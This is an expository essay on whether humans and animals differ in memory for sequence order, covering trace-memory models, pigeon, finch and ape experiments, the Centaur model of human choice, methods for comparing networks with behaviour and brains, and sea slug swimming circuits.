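Ghirlanda and colleagues conclude that people represent the order of arbitrary stimuli faithfully and other animals do not. Defenders of this claim now call it the sequence hypothesis. They think much of human life depends on representing order faithfully, since "killer whale" and "whale killer" mean different things, and turning a door handle before pushing works better than pushing first. The hypothesis allows for specialised skills such as birdsong and the echolocation of bats. It is also compatible with a dog learning to salivate to a bell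 that comes before food but not to one that comes after, because the dog only has to remember what happened just before the food arrived.

A faithful memory for order would also greatly increase the number of situations an animal has to learn about. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, point out that in a world of 20 stimuli, an animal that responds only to the current stimulus has 20 situations to learn about. An animal that distinguishes every ordered pair has 400, and one that distinguishes every ordered triple has 8,000. Most of these situations would never matter to the animal, and a short-lived animal could not learn what to do in all of them.

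None of this shows that people and pigeons use different mechanisms, because one species might learn faster than another by the same mechanism. Better evidence comes from which sequences the animals confuse.

### Trace memory and order memory

Ghirlanda and colleagues propose that an animal keeps a separate memory trace for each stimulus, with a strength m between 0 and 1. The trace grows while the stimulus is present and fades while it is absent:

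dm/dt = r_up × (1 − m) while the stimulus is present

dm/dt = −r_down × m while the stimulus is absent

Here r_up and r_down are constants that set how fast the trace grows and fades. In each second of exposure, the trace closes a fixed fraction of its remaining gap to 1, and in each second without the stimulus, it loses a fixed fraction of its strength.

Suppose that all stimuli last equally long. Suppose also that, during one stimulus, the gap between its trace and the maximum of 1 shrinks to 0.3 of its size, while the trace of an absent stimulus fades to 0.4 of its size. In the sequence AB, the trace of A rises from 0 to 0.70 while A is on, then fades to 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.28 while B is on. The trace of B ends at 0.70. In the sequence AA, the trace of A reaches 0.70 after the first stimulus. The second stimulus shrinks the gap from 0.30 to 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the trace ends at 0.91.

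The animal's whole memory of a sequence is then a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point. The model assumes that two sequences are harder to tell apart the closer their points are when the animal has to respond. AB is at (0.28, 0.70) and BB is at (0, 0.91), so the distance between them is the square root of 0.28² + 0.21², or 0.35.

For comparison, Ghirlanda and colleagues describe a toy order memory with four bits. The first two bits record whether A or B came first, and the last two record which came second. The sequence AB is stored as 1001, with 10 for A in the first position and 01 for B in the second.

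| Sequence | Trace strengths (A, B) | Distance from AB in trace memory | Order memory | Distance from AB in order memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | (0.28, 0.70) | 0 | 1001 | 0 |
| BA | (0.70, 0.28) | 0.59 | 0110 | 2.00 |
| BB | (0, 0.91) | 0.35 | 0101 | 1.41 |
| AA | (0.91, 0) | 0.94 | 1010 | 1.41 |

Trace memory and order memory both distinguish AB from BA, so an animal with either could pass a test on those two sequences, but the two would lead to different mistakes. In trace memory, BB is much more similar to AB than AA is, because AB and BB both leave a strong trace of B and little of A. In order memory, AA and BB are equally similar to AB, since each differs from it in one position.

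To turn distances into responses, the model uses a simple rule. An animal responds more to a sequence the closer it is to the rewarded sequences and the further it is from the unrewarded ones:

R(x) = g + h × (average distance of x from unrewarded sequences − average distance of x from rewarded sequences)

The constants g and h only convert distances into rates of responding. With the numbers above, the part in brackets is 0.63 for AB, 0.39 for BB, −0.16 for BA and −0.40 for AA. An animal with trace memory should therefore respond wrongly most often to BB and least often to AA. Under the same rule, an animal with the four-bit memory should make as many mistakes on BB as on AA, and the fewest on BA.

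The two memories also differ in whether stimulus duration affects them. If the first stimulus lasts eight times as long as the second, its trace almost reaches 1 before it starts to fade, so it ends at 0.40 instead of 0.28. The distance between AB and BA then falls from 0.59 to 0.42, which should make them harder to tell apart. The four bits stay the same however long the stimuli last.

### Signatures in the errors

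Alex Taylor, who studies animal intelligence, contrasts success testing, in which researchers check only whether an animal can solve a problem, with signature testing, in which they look for telltale errors and limits. In *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence* (2015), Taylor complained that a century of success testing had produced much debate but little progress. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues recommend signature testing for machines as well as animals.

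If a pigeon scores 85 per cent at telling AB from BA, that score is almost no evidence of whether it uses trace memory or order memory. Comparing its mistakes on BB and AA would be more informative, because the two kinds of memory should produce different patterns of mistakes on those sequences.

Ghirlanda and colleagues report that pigeons and dogs find AA easiest to tell from AB, followed by BA and then BB, as trace memory predicts. Trace memory also predicts the effect of timing they report. In an experiment where chance performance was about 16 per cent, pigeons reached about 50 per cent after some 7,000 trials when the two stimuli were equally long, but only about 25 per cent after some 9,000 trials when the first was eight times as long as the second.

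The contrast is most striking with longer sequences. Pigeons learned to tell BAB from AAA with 95 per cent accuracy in about 300 trials, but in the same experiment they hardly improved at telling BAB from AAB in about 2,000 trials. With the invented rates used above, the distance from BAB is 1.05 to AAA and 0.12 to AAB. The birds' success with AAA shows that they could see the stimuli, wanted the food and had learned how to respond. Across the experiments on sequences of two or three stimuli, accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower when the two sequences ended in the same stimulus, and 18 points lower when they shared their last two stimuli.

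Lind and Jon-And discuss a study in which van Heijningen and colleagues, who were looking for rules, trained zebra finches to respond to the sound sequences ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. When tested on new sequences, the birds mostly responded to ABAB and BABA and ignored ABBA and BAAB. They should have done the opposite if they had learned to respond whenever a sequence began and ended with the same sound.

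Trace memory predicts this, because the first of four sounds has largely faded by the end. ABBA therefore resembles BBA, which the birds had learned to ignore, and BABA resembles ABA, which they had learned to respond to. With the same invented rates, ABBA is 0.03 from BBA and 0.10 from ABA. The prediction does not depend much on the exact rates, as long as traces fade fairly quickly.

The experimenters suggested that the finches might instead have learned to hold back whenever a sound came twice in a row, as it does in both ABBA and BAAB. In a second round of training, the birds could no longer use repeats to tell the sequences apart. They did much worse, and only two reached the learning criterion. Trace memory predicts this poor performance, since the birds now had to tell ABBA from BBA, but a bird that had relied on repeats would also struggle without them. A sequence such as AABA would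 separate the two explanations better. It contains a repeat, but its trace is close to that of ABA, so a finch with trace memory should respond to it and a finch that avoids repeats should not.

Signatures can also suggest that two species succeed at the same task through different mechanisms. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, discussed earlier, describes a task in which monkeys and pigeons learn to touch five items in a fixed order. Researchers then show them two of the items at a time. Monkeys take longer to touch the first item of a pair if it comes later in the list, and longer to touch the second if more list items come between the two, as if they were running through the list in their heads. Pigeons show neither effect. The review treats this as evidence for two mechanisms, but also raises the possibility that the effects were missing because the sudden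 change from five items to two might have hidden what the pigeons knew.

### How good the trace model is

Ghirlanda and colleagues fitted their model to 68 datasets. Its predictions differed from the animals' responding by 5.9 per cent on average, and the mean correlation between the two was 0.88. That is impressive for such a simple model, especially as the datasets include stimuli from 0.1 to 12 seconds long and gaps of up to 50 seconds.

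The fit is less decisive than it sounds. The researchers fitted r_up, r_down and the two constants in the response rule separately for each experiment, and they allowed a third, slower rate of fading for blank intervals. A dataset with only a few sequences may not constrain that many numbers tightly. The four-bit memory was only an illustration, so its failure to match animals' errors doesn't rule out more realistic memories for order, such as one that sometimes mixes up positions.

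The evidence from people is weaker still. People learned to reject BA, AA and BB at about the same speed, which fits order memory better than trace memory. But they were almost perfect within 25 trials per sequence, so they made too few mistakes to reveal much about the mechanism. Ghirlanda and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how people overcome the limits of traces. People may put the rule into words, such as "blue first, then yellow", but that wouldn't explain how they came to represent "first" and "then", which language itself seems to require.

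Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, raise a different objection to the trace model. In that model, the distance between two sequences is the same on the first trial as on the thousandth, yet animals improve slowly over hundreds of trials. They argue that something must accumulate from one trial to the next, and that it is a lasting representation of the sequence.

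They imagine a node in memory, perhaps a group of neurons, that receives signals from the representations of A and B. If the signal from A takes slightly longer to arrive, the two signals arrive together when A comes slightly before B, so this node responds most strongly to AB. Another node with the opposite delay responds most strongly to BA. Each response strengthens a node a little, but the node's strength decays unless it reaches a fixed threshold. If the delays are small and the signals fade slowly, AB activates both nodes almost equally, and the difference between them builds up only over many trials. They suggest that this happens in most animals, whereas in people evolution has adjusted the delays so that the nodes differ sharply from the start, and perhaps also made them gain strength faster when order matters.

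The objection shows that the trace model is incomplete, not that animals lack trace memory. The model describes how animals perform after a period of training, not how they learn. A defender could add a learning process in which animals take longer to learn to tell apart sequences with similar traces, as they do with similar single stimuli. Lotem and Halpern's alternative is also only a sketch for this task, and they do not fit it to the 68 datasets.

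If their proposal is right, people and pigeons form representations of sequences by the same steps, with different settings. Someone interested in those steps would say people and pigeons share a mechanism, while someone interested in what the settings make possible might say only people have a mechanism for order.

### The bonobo test

The 2017 review contained no experiments on apes, the animals for which the comparison with people matters most. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested four bonobos on a touchscreen. The screen showed one of two colours, A or B, for a second and then, after a short pause, either the same colour again or the other one. The bonobos had to press a left-hand button after AB and a right-hand button after BA, AA or BB. Half of the trials were AB, so an ape could not gain by always pressing the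 same side.

After an average of 2,370 trials the bonobos had not learned the task. In their last 120 trials they were right on 46 per cent of AB trials, 52 per cent of AA, 52 per cent of BA and 50 per cent of BB. Five students who did nearly the same test using a computer mouse averaged 79 per cent correct after about 22 trials.

Trace memory does not explain why the bonobos failed so completely, so these results support the sequence hypothesis less strongly than they appear to. An ape that ignored the first colour and pressed left only when the last one was B would have been correct on AB, BA and AA, and wrong only on BB. Since BB made up one trial in six, this rule would have earned about 83 per cent. Two of the same bonobos could register the colour they had just seen. In a separate test, they picked out the matching colour immediately afterwards 85 and 88 per cent of the time, though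 this fell to 58 and 57 per cent after five seconds. Besides any trouble remembering order, then, the bonobos failed to learn which button went with which colour, possibly because they found the task as a whole difficult. Even the simplest version of the matching test, with the sample still on the screen, had taken them about 1,700 trials to learn.

Each student stopped after getting 80 per cent of the last 20 trials right, a score someone could reach by using only the last-colour rule. Lind and colleagues plotted the results for each sequence and say that the students learned all four almost immediately, but a student would have seen BB only about four times in 22 trials. The score of over 95 per cent in the 2017 comparison is better evidence that people don't rely on the last colour.

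Lind and colleagues also tried to test the trace model directly. Two bonobos saw two pictures in succession and then chose from four pictures, including the two they had just seen. The researchers varied how long each picture stayed on the screen, since a longer exposure should leave a stronger trace. Overall, one bonobo chose the later picture 87 times and the earlier one 29 times, and the other chose the later picture 69 times and the earlier one 25 times. Either a fading trace or a habit of attending to the last thing on the screen would produce this preference. Varying the durations could have distinguished these explanations, but it had no reliable effect on the bonobos' choices; Lind and colleagues call the test uninformative.

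### Whether the animals understood the task

An animal might fail at sequence discrimination because it cannot remember the order, or because it never works out that order matters. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, call the second problem the inference problem. People have years of experience with songs, sentences, recipes and school tests, so they readily guess that the order of two colours might be important, but an ape has little reason to treat two flashes of colour as a sequence.

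Something similar happens when children match relations. A child who sees a pair of identical shapes should choose another pair of identical shapes over a pair of different shapes. Four-year-olds usually do badly because they look for the same object rather than the same relation. But they can pass after practice on a simpler matching task, without anyone explaining the rule. They already had the ability, and the practice changed what they looked for.

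Ghirlanda and colleagues considered whether instructions gave people an unfair advantage. They argued that animals get hundreds or thousands of practice trials with the apparatus, and that people's instructions rarely reveal the correct response. This addresses the concern that people know how the equipment works, but people may also have an advantage because they may already expect order to matter.

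Comparisons within one experiment do not fully answer it either. The pigeons that told BAB from AAA but not from AAB clearly understood that some sequences led to food. But a bird that treated the stimuli as separate events and responded whenever the last one was B would perform the same way. An animal could therefore make these errors either because it cannot represent order or because it has not realised that it should.

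The format of a task can greatly affect how quickly animals learn it, even when the rule stays the same. According to *Age affects pigeons' (Columba livia) memory capacity but not representation of serial order*, pigeons needed an average of 34 trials to learn to stop a response in a computer task, but only two in a comparable physical task.

Reindl and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the order has a visible physical effect. An experimenter puts two items, one after the other, into an upright tube on top of a box. Each item is either a ball of paper towel (A) or a reward (B). If the towel goes in first, it blocks the tube and the reward rests on top of it. If the reward goes in first, it falls through into the box, out of reach. After AA the tube holds only towels, and after BB it is empty. The participant can point to the tube or to a second container with a smaller reward,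 and should choose the tube only after AB.

In the causal version, the experimenter tips out the tube when a participant chooses it, so the reward falls out after AB. In the second version, the experimenter leaves the tube alone and opens a separate small box, which holds a reward only after AB. The order of the items predicts the reward equally well in both versions, but in the second there is no physical reason for this.

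The researchers tested 77 adults, 239 children aged 3 to 11, 13 chimpanzees, and more than 20 each of capuchin and squirrel monkeys. Adults got 81 per cent right in the causal version and 69 per cent in the version without the causal connection. The difference was larger for children, who got 78 and 52 per cent right. Without the causal connection, children's performance stayed about the same until the age of 10, and only the 11-year-olds did as well as children who saw the reward come out of the tube.

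The children's results are the best evidence for the inference problem. Eight-year-olds have no trouble with word order, so a score near 50 per cent on the arbitrary version can't mean that they are unable to represent which of two things came first. However, the children had only 12 test trials, while the bonobos had more than 2,000. The longer an animal keeps failing, the less plausible it is that it hasn't noticed what matters, although an animal can also settle into a habit that earns enough rewards that it doesn't look for anything better. Reindl and colleagues cite the psychologists Zentall and Peng, who suggest that tasks of this kind may get animals stuck attending to the last stimulus.

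The causal version may also change the mechanism a participant needs. A child can imagine the towel blocking the tube and the reward landing on it. She then only has to keep track of the tube's current state, not remember the order of the items. If she solves the task this way, her better score shows that causal framing helped her, but not that she had a memory for order that the arbitrary task failed to detect.

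Either trace memory or the temptation of the reward could explain the children's errors. In the causal version, they were right on 89 per cent of AA trials, 74 per cent of BA and 42 per cent of BB, the order that trace memory predicts. But AA involves no reward, BA one and BB two, so a child tempted to point wherever she has seen rewards go would make the same mistakes. The two explanations would make different predictions if the rewarded sequence did not use the reward as a stimulus.

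Only three of the 13 chimpanzees, all in the causal version, completed the planned 300 test trials, and none passed within them. One, Masindi, passed after 324 trials. To pass, she had to respond correctly on all six trials where she should refuse the tube and on at least four of the six AB trials, in two consecutive sessions. A chimpanzee that based its choice on the last item could not have met this criterion, because it would have chosen the tube after BB.

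Reindl and colleagues compare this with the bonobos' failure after 2,370 trials, and suggest that earlier studies made the gap between people and apes look larger than it is. They are right to be cautious, because the comparison rests on one young and apparently motivated chimpanzee, and the species, apparatus and course of training all differed. No chimpanzee completed the test without the causal connection, so we cannot tell whether that connection is what helped Masindi.

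Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) argue in a reply, *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence*, that the new results support the sequence hypothesis. Monkeys and apes found the task very difficult, and people reached the criterion much sooner than Masindi did. They also object that Reindl and colleagues never considered whether trace memory could explain the apes' performance.

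Some of this overstates the evidence. The monkeys never reached the two-item test, because nearly all of them failed in training. In one part of the training, they had to remember whether the tube was already blocked while they watched a single item go in, and Reindl and colleagues concede that this might count as a kind of sequence task. But the monkeys may also have struggled to stop themselves pointing to where they had just seen food disappear. Only 3 of the 39 adults in the causal version and 1 of the 38 in the other version met the criterion in their 12 trials. Those four were faster than Masindi, but the experiment doesn't show how long the rest would have taken.

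The point about trace memory is much stronger. Masindi's success is compatible with trace memory, since it gives each of the four sequences a different representation, and pigeons eventually reach 85 per cent on a similar task. Masindi had 324 trials across all four sequences, while the pigeons had 1,000 with each, but this would show only that a chimpanzee learned faster, not that it remembered order. Instead of counting trials to a criterion, Lind and colleagues recommend comparing several discriminations, and they name AB against A alone, AB against BA, and AB against B alone. With the invented rates used above, and a single stimulus of the same length, the trace distances are 0.82, 0.59 and 0.28, so an animal that relies on traces should find each discrimination harder than the one before. An animal that remembers what came in each position should find all three about equally difficult.

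## Models fitted to behaviour and brain activity

Signature testing needs a theory that predicts which mistakes will occur. Researchers often have no such theory for a large neural network, so they use a more general test, measuring how well the network predicts people's responses on individual trials or their brain activity.

### Agreement on individual trials

Suppose the person and the pigeon from the earlier example each get 95 of the same 100 trials right. They might fail on the same five trials or on ten different ones. Error consistency is a measure of this overlap. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels over Symbols*, calculate it with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement beyond chance:

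κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of trials on which both subjects are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance, given their scores. If both score 0.95 on 100 trials, c_exp is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. If all five of their errors coincide, κ is 1. If none do, the subjects agree on 90 trials and κ is −0.05. If two errors coincide, κ is 0.37, and a third would raise it to 0.58, so the measure is unreliable when both subjects make very few mistakes.

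Bai and colleagues gave people and networks memory tasks in which they saw a series of pictures and judged whether a later one matched an earlier one in, for example, category or position. Their main measure, which is related to error consistency, was the correlation across trials between a model's probability of answering correctly and the share of people who did. General-purpose models that process both images and text came close to or exceeded human accuracy, but they reproduced the pattern of human responses less well than most of the smaller networks the researchers had trained on the tasks using pictures.

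Some of the smaller networks received symbolic codes for the objects instead of pictures, and these networks matched people less well. When the researchers kept the recurrent weights of networks trained on codes unchanged but gave the networks pictures as input, they matched people about as well as networks trained on pictures from the start. The extra agreement therefore came mostly from the input, presumably because some pictures are hard for both people and networks. This agreement is poor evidence that people and networks remember the pictures in the same way.

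### Centaur

Researchers can also score a model on the probabilities it gives to people's choices. For each choice, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did. The average over all choices is the negative log-likelihood. A perfect predictor scores 0, and a model that gives two options equal probability scores 0.69.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used this measure to test Centaur, a model meant to predict behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. They built Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, which holds data from 160 psychology experiments with over 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They turned each participant's session into one long text and trained a small set of added weights to make the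 participant's responses more probable. They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Reward-learning task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

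Lower scores are better. Centaur's score on new participants was equivalent to giving each choice they made a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models, and it beat those models in all but one experiment. The gap in the third row is partly due to the competing model's settings, which came from a version with two options.

The two-step task is the familiar task with a new story. In its usual version, a player chooses one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the other one. The player then chooses one of two aliens on that planet, and each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly. Suppose a rocket makes an unusual flight and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever led to treasure (model-free learning) will choose the same rocket again, while one who uses knowledge of the routes (model-based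 learning) will switch to the rocket that usually flies to that planet. People vary between the two, and Centaur's simulated players varied in much the same way when Binz and colleagues let it play by itself, feeding its own choices back to it.

This is a signature in the sense used earlier, and a better test than a match in average reward. But Centaur was trained to predict the human choices in Psych-101, which includes the two-step task, so the gaming problem described earlier applies here too.

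Binz and colleagues make fairly modest claims for Centaur in places. They call a model that predicts behaviour a first step towards a unified theory of cognition, and say the next step is to turn Centaur into such a theory. They suggest examining its internal activity for hypotheses that researchers could then test on people. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, say that an earlier version claimed more and that Binz and colleagues toned it down for publication, although the abstract of the preprint, *Centaur* (2024), also refers to a first step. Orr and colleagues think even the direction is wrong, and that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". Helmholtz Munich's publicity was bolder than the paper, with the title *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

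Binz and colleagues also show that Centaur can be useful even if it doesn't work as people do. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure of fit that penalises adjustable settings, where lower is better, this strategy scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the strategy missed, and found people siding with a more reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, which scored 71.7. Centaur's predictions showed that these choices were predictable, but the explanation came from the simpler model. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*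 (2026), the Centaur team has since developed this method further.

### The LAPITHS critique

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to treating Centaur's success as evidence of human-like computation. They call this the ascription fallacy, and LAPITHS is their framework for avoiding it. In their main experiment, which used the two-step task, they gave five general-purpose language models a file about the task to consult, without training them on Psych-101, and compared each model's choices with 300 human decisions. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, where lower is better, which was slightly worse than Centaur (0.51) but better than the cognitive model (0.61).

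These scores are not directly comparable. Binz and colleagues read Centaur's probabilities directly from the model. Da Pelo and colleagues could not do this with hosted models, so they asked for each decision 150 times and counted the answers. They used a setting meant to produce the most likely answer every time, so although the answers still varied somewhat, their frequencies may not match the probabilities the model would assign. Da Pelo and colleagues advise caution about the comparison.

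A bigger problem is that the file listed, for each trial, which planet each rocket would reach and which aliens would hand over treasure, which no human player could know. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current trial's rewards, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to the score for guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any good language model can predict what people do on this task from the information people have.

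The comparison unintentionally supports the argument against inferring mechanism from fit. If the scores are roughly right, a system that looks up the payoffs in advance can predict human choices nearly as well as Centaur does, and people do not play that way. The claim that Centaur predicts behaviour still stands, since it had the best score and Da Pelo and colleagues tested only one of its many tasks. Their result undermines the further claim that such a score makes Centaur a plausible account of how people choose.

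Da Pelo and colleagues also give Centaur 0.42 on a scale of cognitive plausibility from 0 to 1. Half of the rating depends on whether Centaur's mechanism meets four requirements from theories of human learning. They judge that Centaur keeps information available between the two choices, but lacks human limits on memory, does not update its estimates after each reward, and does not explicitly combine the routes with the value of each planet. The last two judgments are weak because they rest on Centaur's design and training, and not on its internal activity. Centaur's weights stay fixed during a game, but its activity changes with every result in the text, and a network can learn to carry out a calculation that nobody programmed.

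Binz and colleagues found that people respond more slowly when Centaur's predictions of their choices are less certain, and presented this as a success beyond predicting choices. But people are generally slower when their choices are less predictable, so any model that estimates choice probabilities well will also predict reaction times. The result therefore adds little independent evidence about mechanism.

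Other critics suspected that Centaur relied on shortcuts, such as a participant's tendency to repeat earlier choices. Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* by training 14 smaller models on Psych-101. When they replaced the details of stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders but kept the choices, the models lost about three quarters of what they had learned. These smaller models, at least, used much more than the history of choices.

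However, a model can use the same information as people without processing it in the same way. On new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion weights could match a reproduction of Centaur with 70 billion, so a good score on this test hardly distinguishes one network from another. Larger models did better on 18 experiments outside the training set, but only 3 of the 14 models beat the best model not trained on human choices. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models are not theories of cognition, and recommend using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, as a target for simpler theories.

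### Predicting brain activity

Brain recordings might seem to get closer to the mechanism. The usual method is to give a person and a network the same material, and to record the activity of a brain region and of the network's units, x₁ to xₙ. A program then finds the weights that make this sum as close as possible to the recorded activity:

predicted activity = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It does this on some of the trials. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on the others.

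Such a score can be very high even when the two systems remember different things. Suppose that a region of a pigeon's brain holds the fading trace of A from the previous section, with a strength of 0.28 after AB, 0.70 after BA, 0.91 after AA and 0 after BB. A network with the four-bit order memory has one unit that is on if A came first and another that is on if A came second. The best linear prediction is:

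trace of A = 0.0175 + 0.245 × (A first) + 0.665 × (A second)

The fit misses each of the four strengths by only 0.0175, and the correlation is above 0.99. Unlike the pigeon, the network records position, but its fitted weights give the second position nearly three times as much influence as the first, which mimics the effect of fading.

Binz and colleagues applied linear prediction to brain scans of 94 people who had played the two-step task. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's at every layer they compared, and much better than the variables of a conventional cognitive model. The comparison with Llama is fairer because the two networks are nearly the same size. A cognitive model has far fewer variables to combine, so it might predict less even if its account of learning were correct. The advantage over Llama suggests that training on choices made information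 relevant to brain activity easier to extract, but the example above shows that this implies little about the steps that use that information.

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that high correlations with brain activity are easy to get. They prompted three language models to give activity levels for 14 brain regions at each decision, and the results correlated with human scans at 0.86 to 0.93. Centaur's highest correlation was about 0.37, but Da Pelo and colleagues concede that the results are not comparable. They compared the 14 regions with one another at a single moment, and their instructions included an example of a typical pattern. If some regions are always more active than others in this task, a model could score well by copying the example every time. Binz and colleagues measured whether Centaur could predict how activity in each region changed from one moment to the next, which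 is much harder. The experiment by Da Pelo and colleagues therefore hardly affects what Binz and colleagues claim about Centaur.

### Recovering a known model

Nobody knows the true mechanism in a brain, so it is hard to check whether the best-fitting model is the right one. Researchers can check their method for choosing a model on artificial data, where they know which model produced the responses. Avitan and Golan (2025) used this check, called model recovery, on 20 neural networks for vision in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*.

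Avitan and Golan began with 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. A network can make this judgment by finding the two pictures that produce the most similar internal activity and rejecting the third. They fitted each of 20 networks to the human data by finding the linear transformation of its activity that best predicted people's answers, and added enough randomness to make its answers as variable as people's. They then generated artificial answers from one fitted network and refitted all 20 networks to those answers from scratch. Recovery succeeded if the network that had generated the answers also predicted new ones best.

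They ran this test 600 times for each dataset size, with each network taking 30 turns as the source. Guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time. Recovery improved with more data but levelled off below 80 per cent, even with millions of answers. Some networks also tended to be selected when they had not produced the data. Because these mistakes were systematic, more of the same data would not correct them.

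The transformation causes much of the trouble. For a network with 1,000 units in the relevant layer, it contains a million adjustable weights, which can stretch some differences between pictures and shrink others. Fitting brings each network closer to the data, and therefore closer to the other networks. This is how the order memory above became almost indistinguishable from a trace memory. Networks whose activity still varies along many independent dimensions after fitting can also match more patterns, whatever their original organisation. Testing on new pictures guards against fitting noise in the data, but a wrong network can still pass if fitting has made it resemble the right one.

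A success rate approaching 80 per cent is still far better than chance, and less flexible fitting makes the networks easier to tell apart, though it also makes their predictions worse. But the conditions were favourable, because the correct network was always among the candidates. When researchers compare networks with people, probably none of the candidates is correct, and the network that fits best may only imitate people more closely than the others do.

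### Whether prediction is enough

In a much-discussed critique of neural networks as models of human vision, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that good predictions on a set of pictures do not establish that a network sees as people do, because different features of the pictures tend to occur together. If a person recognises cats by their outline and a network recognises them by their fur, they will agree about nearly every photograph of a cat. They would disagree about a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Bowers and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind, which vary one factor at a time to test a specific hypothesis.

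Some commentators accepted that predictive power is not sufficient, especially when the pictures lack variety, but replied that it is necessary and a good start. That holds for a complete model, but a correct account of one step, such as how people remember order, can predict choices poorly if it leaves out attention, habit and boredom. A large network may pick up all three without getting any step right. Lin (2023), in *The scientific value of explanation and prediction*, expects the critique to lead to work that reconciles the two kinds of model. A good example is the study of expert ratings, in which Centaur's predictions helped to improve an explanation that researchers can test separately.

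### Judging a model as if it were another animal

Even two brains of the same species do not match neuron for neuron, so mapping a model to a brain requires some flexibility. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose deciding how much by comparing animals with each other. Researchers first find the strictest set of mappings that predicts one animal's brain activity from another's as accurately as possible. They then use the same set of mappings between the model and the animals, in both directions, to test whether the model is as similar to the animals as they are to each other.

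Predicting in both directions would show the difference in the pigeon example. The order memory predicts the trace of A almost perfectly, but the traces of A and B together predict whether A came first with a correlation of only 0.35. The result also depends on how strict the mapping is, because all four sequences leave different traces and a sufficiently flexible mapping could recover the order from them perfectly.

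Thobani and colleagues first tried this on a simulated population of networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Linear prediction between corresponding layers was only moderately accurate because each unit applies a nonlinear function to its summed input, as in the zippering result described earlier. Predictions improved greatly when they inverted that function, fitted a linear mapping and then applied the function again. This mapping was about as accurate as a far more flexible one, and better at telling different layers apart. Pairing individual units was too strict and did worse on both measures. They also report mappings for recordings from mice and people that predict activity well and still distinguish brain areas. They conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting activity and identifying mechanisms.

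This conclusion seems to conflict with Avitan and Golan's, but the tests were different. A mapping that tells one layer or brain area from another well may still fail to identify which of 20 networks produced a set of noisy choices.

The standard also depends on which animals or people are in the group. In the two-step task, some people rely on the routes and others mostly repeat choices that were rewarded. If the group includes both, a mapping has to be loose enough to connect their brains, so a model that learns in either way might pass. Researchers could avoid this by first grouping people by strategy, but they would need separate evidence of who uses which one.

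## Circuits of animals that behave alike

Mapping one brain's activity onto another's doesn't show how each brain produces that activity. In a few animals, researchers can trace the connections between individual neurons. Sea slugs suit this work because many of their neurons are large and easy to recognise. Tamvacakis, Lillvis and colleagues explain in *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability* (2022) that researchers can record from the same neuron in hundreds of slugs and find its counterpart in other species.

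### Two sea slugs with the same swim

*Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* are related sea slugs that both swim by bending their bodies from side to side. *SEA SLUG SWIMMING SURPRISE*, a commentary on research into how they swim, notes that neuroscientists have historically assumed that related species with the same behaviour must produce it by the same neural mechanism.

In each species the rhythm comes from a central pattern generator, a small circuit that can produce rhythmic activity by itself. Both species have three corresponding neurons on each side of the brain, called Si1, Si2 and Si3. Researchers match neurons like these by their anatomy and chemistry. *Neurochemical and Neuroanatomical Identification of Central Pattern Generator Neuron Homologues in Nudipleura* explains that researchers can't rely on a neuron's part in behaviour, because the behaviour may differ between species.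 Matching by anatomy and chemistry also keeps the comparison from being circular, because it doesn't assume that the neurons do the same job.

Sakurai and Katz, in *A natural example of different circuit architectures for analogous behaviors in different species*, recorded from these neurons and found that they connect differently. Some connections excite the receiving neuron, making it more likely to fire, and others inhibit it. In Melibe, Si1 and Si2 on each side inhibit their counterparts on the other side. In Dendronotus, the two Si1 neurons don't inhibit each other and don't help to generate the rhythm, but their steady firing starts the swim and speeds it up. Si3 differs too:

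| | Melibe | Dendronotus |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of Si3 | Inhibits Si1 on the other side | Excites Si2 on the other side |
| Timing of Si3's bursts | A quarter of a cycle after Si1 and Si2 on the other side | Slightly before Si2 on the other side |
| Silencing Si3 with an electric current | Slows the rhythm | Suppresses the rhythm |
| Blocking Si3's connections with curare | Slows the rhythm | Abolishes the rhythm |

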